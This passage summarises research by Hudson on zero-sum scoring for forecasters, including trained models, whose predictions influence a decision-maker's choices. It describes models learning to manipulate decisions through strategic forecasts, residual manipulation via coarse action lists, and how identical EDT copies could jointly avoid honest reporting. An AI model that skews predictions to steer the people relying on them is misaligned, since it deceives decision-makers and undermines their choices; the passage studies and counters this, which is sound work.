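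Hudson's zero-sum scoring removes this incentive by giving each forecaster its own score minus the average score of the others. Suppose two forecasters both understate the first action's chance as 20%, so the decision-maker chooses the second. Each receives zero. If she acts on the more favourable forecast for each action, either forecaster can make her choose the first action by honestly reporting its chance as 50%. That forecaster's expected score is then 0.223 higher than its rival's, so joint understatement is not an equilibrium.

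Hudson proves that if the forecasters know the true chances, then in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes her preferred action and every forecaster reports honestly about it. Among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones can guarantee this. The forecasters have weaker reasons to be honest about actions she does not take, because nobody scores those forecasts. If she is willing to pick randomly among several acceptable actions, she can give the forecasters a strict incentive to be honest about each one.

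Hudson also trained models in a simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately let training include the effect of each prediction on the decision. Without zero-sum scoring, the models became more accurate about the actions taken, but their accuracy across all actions improved early and then declined, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy increased and her results kept improving. Zero-sum scoring also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. It worked fastest when the two competing predictions came from the same model but differed slightly.

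The theorems assume that all the forecasters have the same information, and the experiments are far simpler than real decisions. The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about individual dishes, so a forecaster could still influence her choice of dish by predicting that she will not enjoy her meal. A bank regulator who asked what would happen if she guaranteed deposits would face a similar problem, because the published answer could still affect how many depositors withdrew their money.

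The equilibrium argument also depends on the forecasters' decision theory, because it assumes that each forecaster treats its rivals' reports as fixed. If two exact copies follow EDT, each expects the other to match its report. Their scores then cancel whatever they report, so neither has any reason to prefer an honest report.
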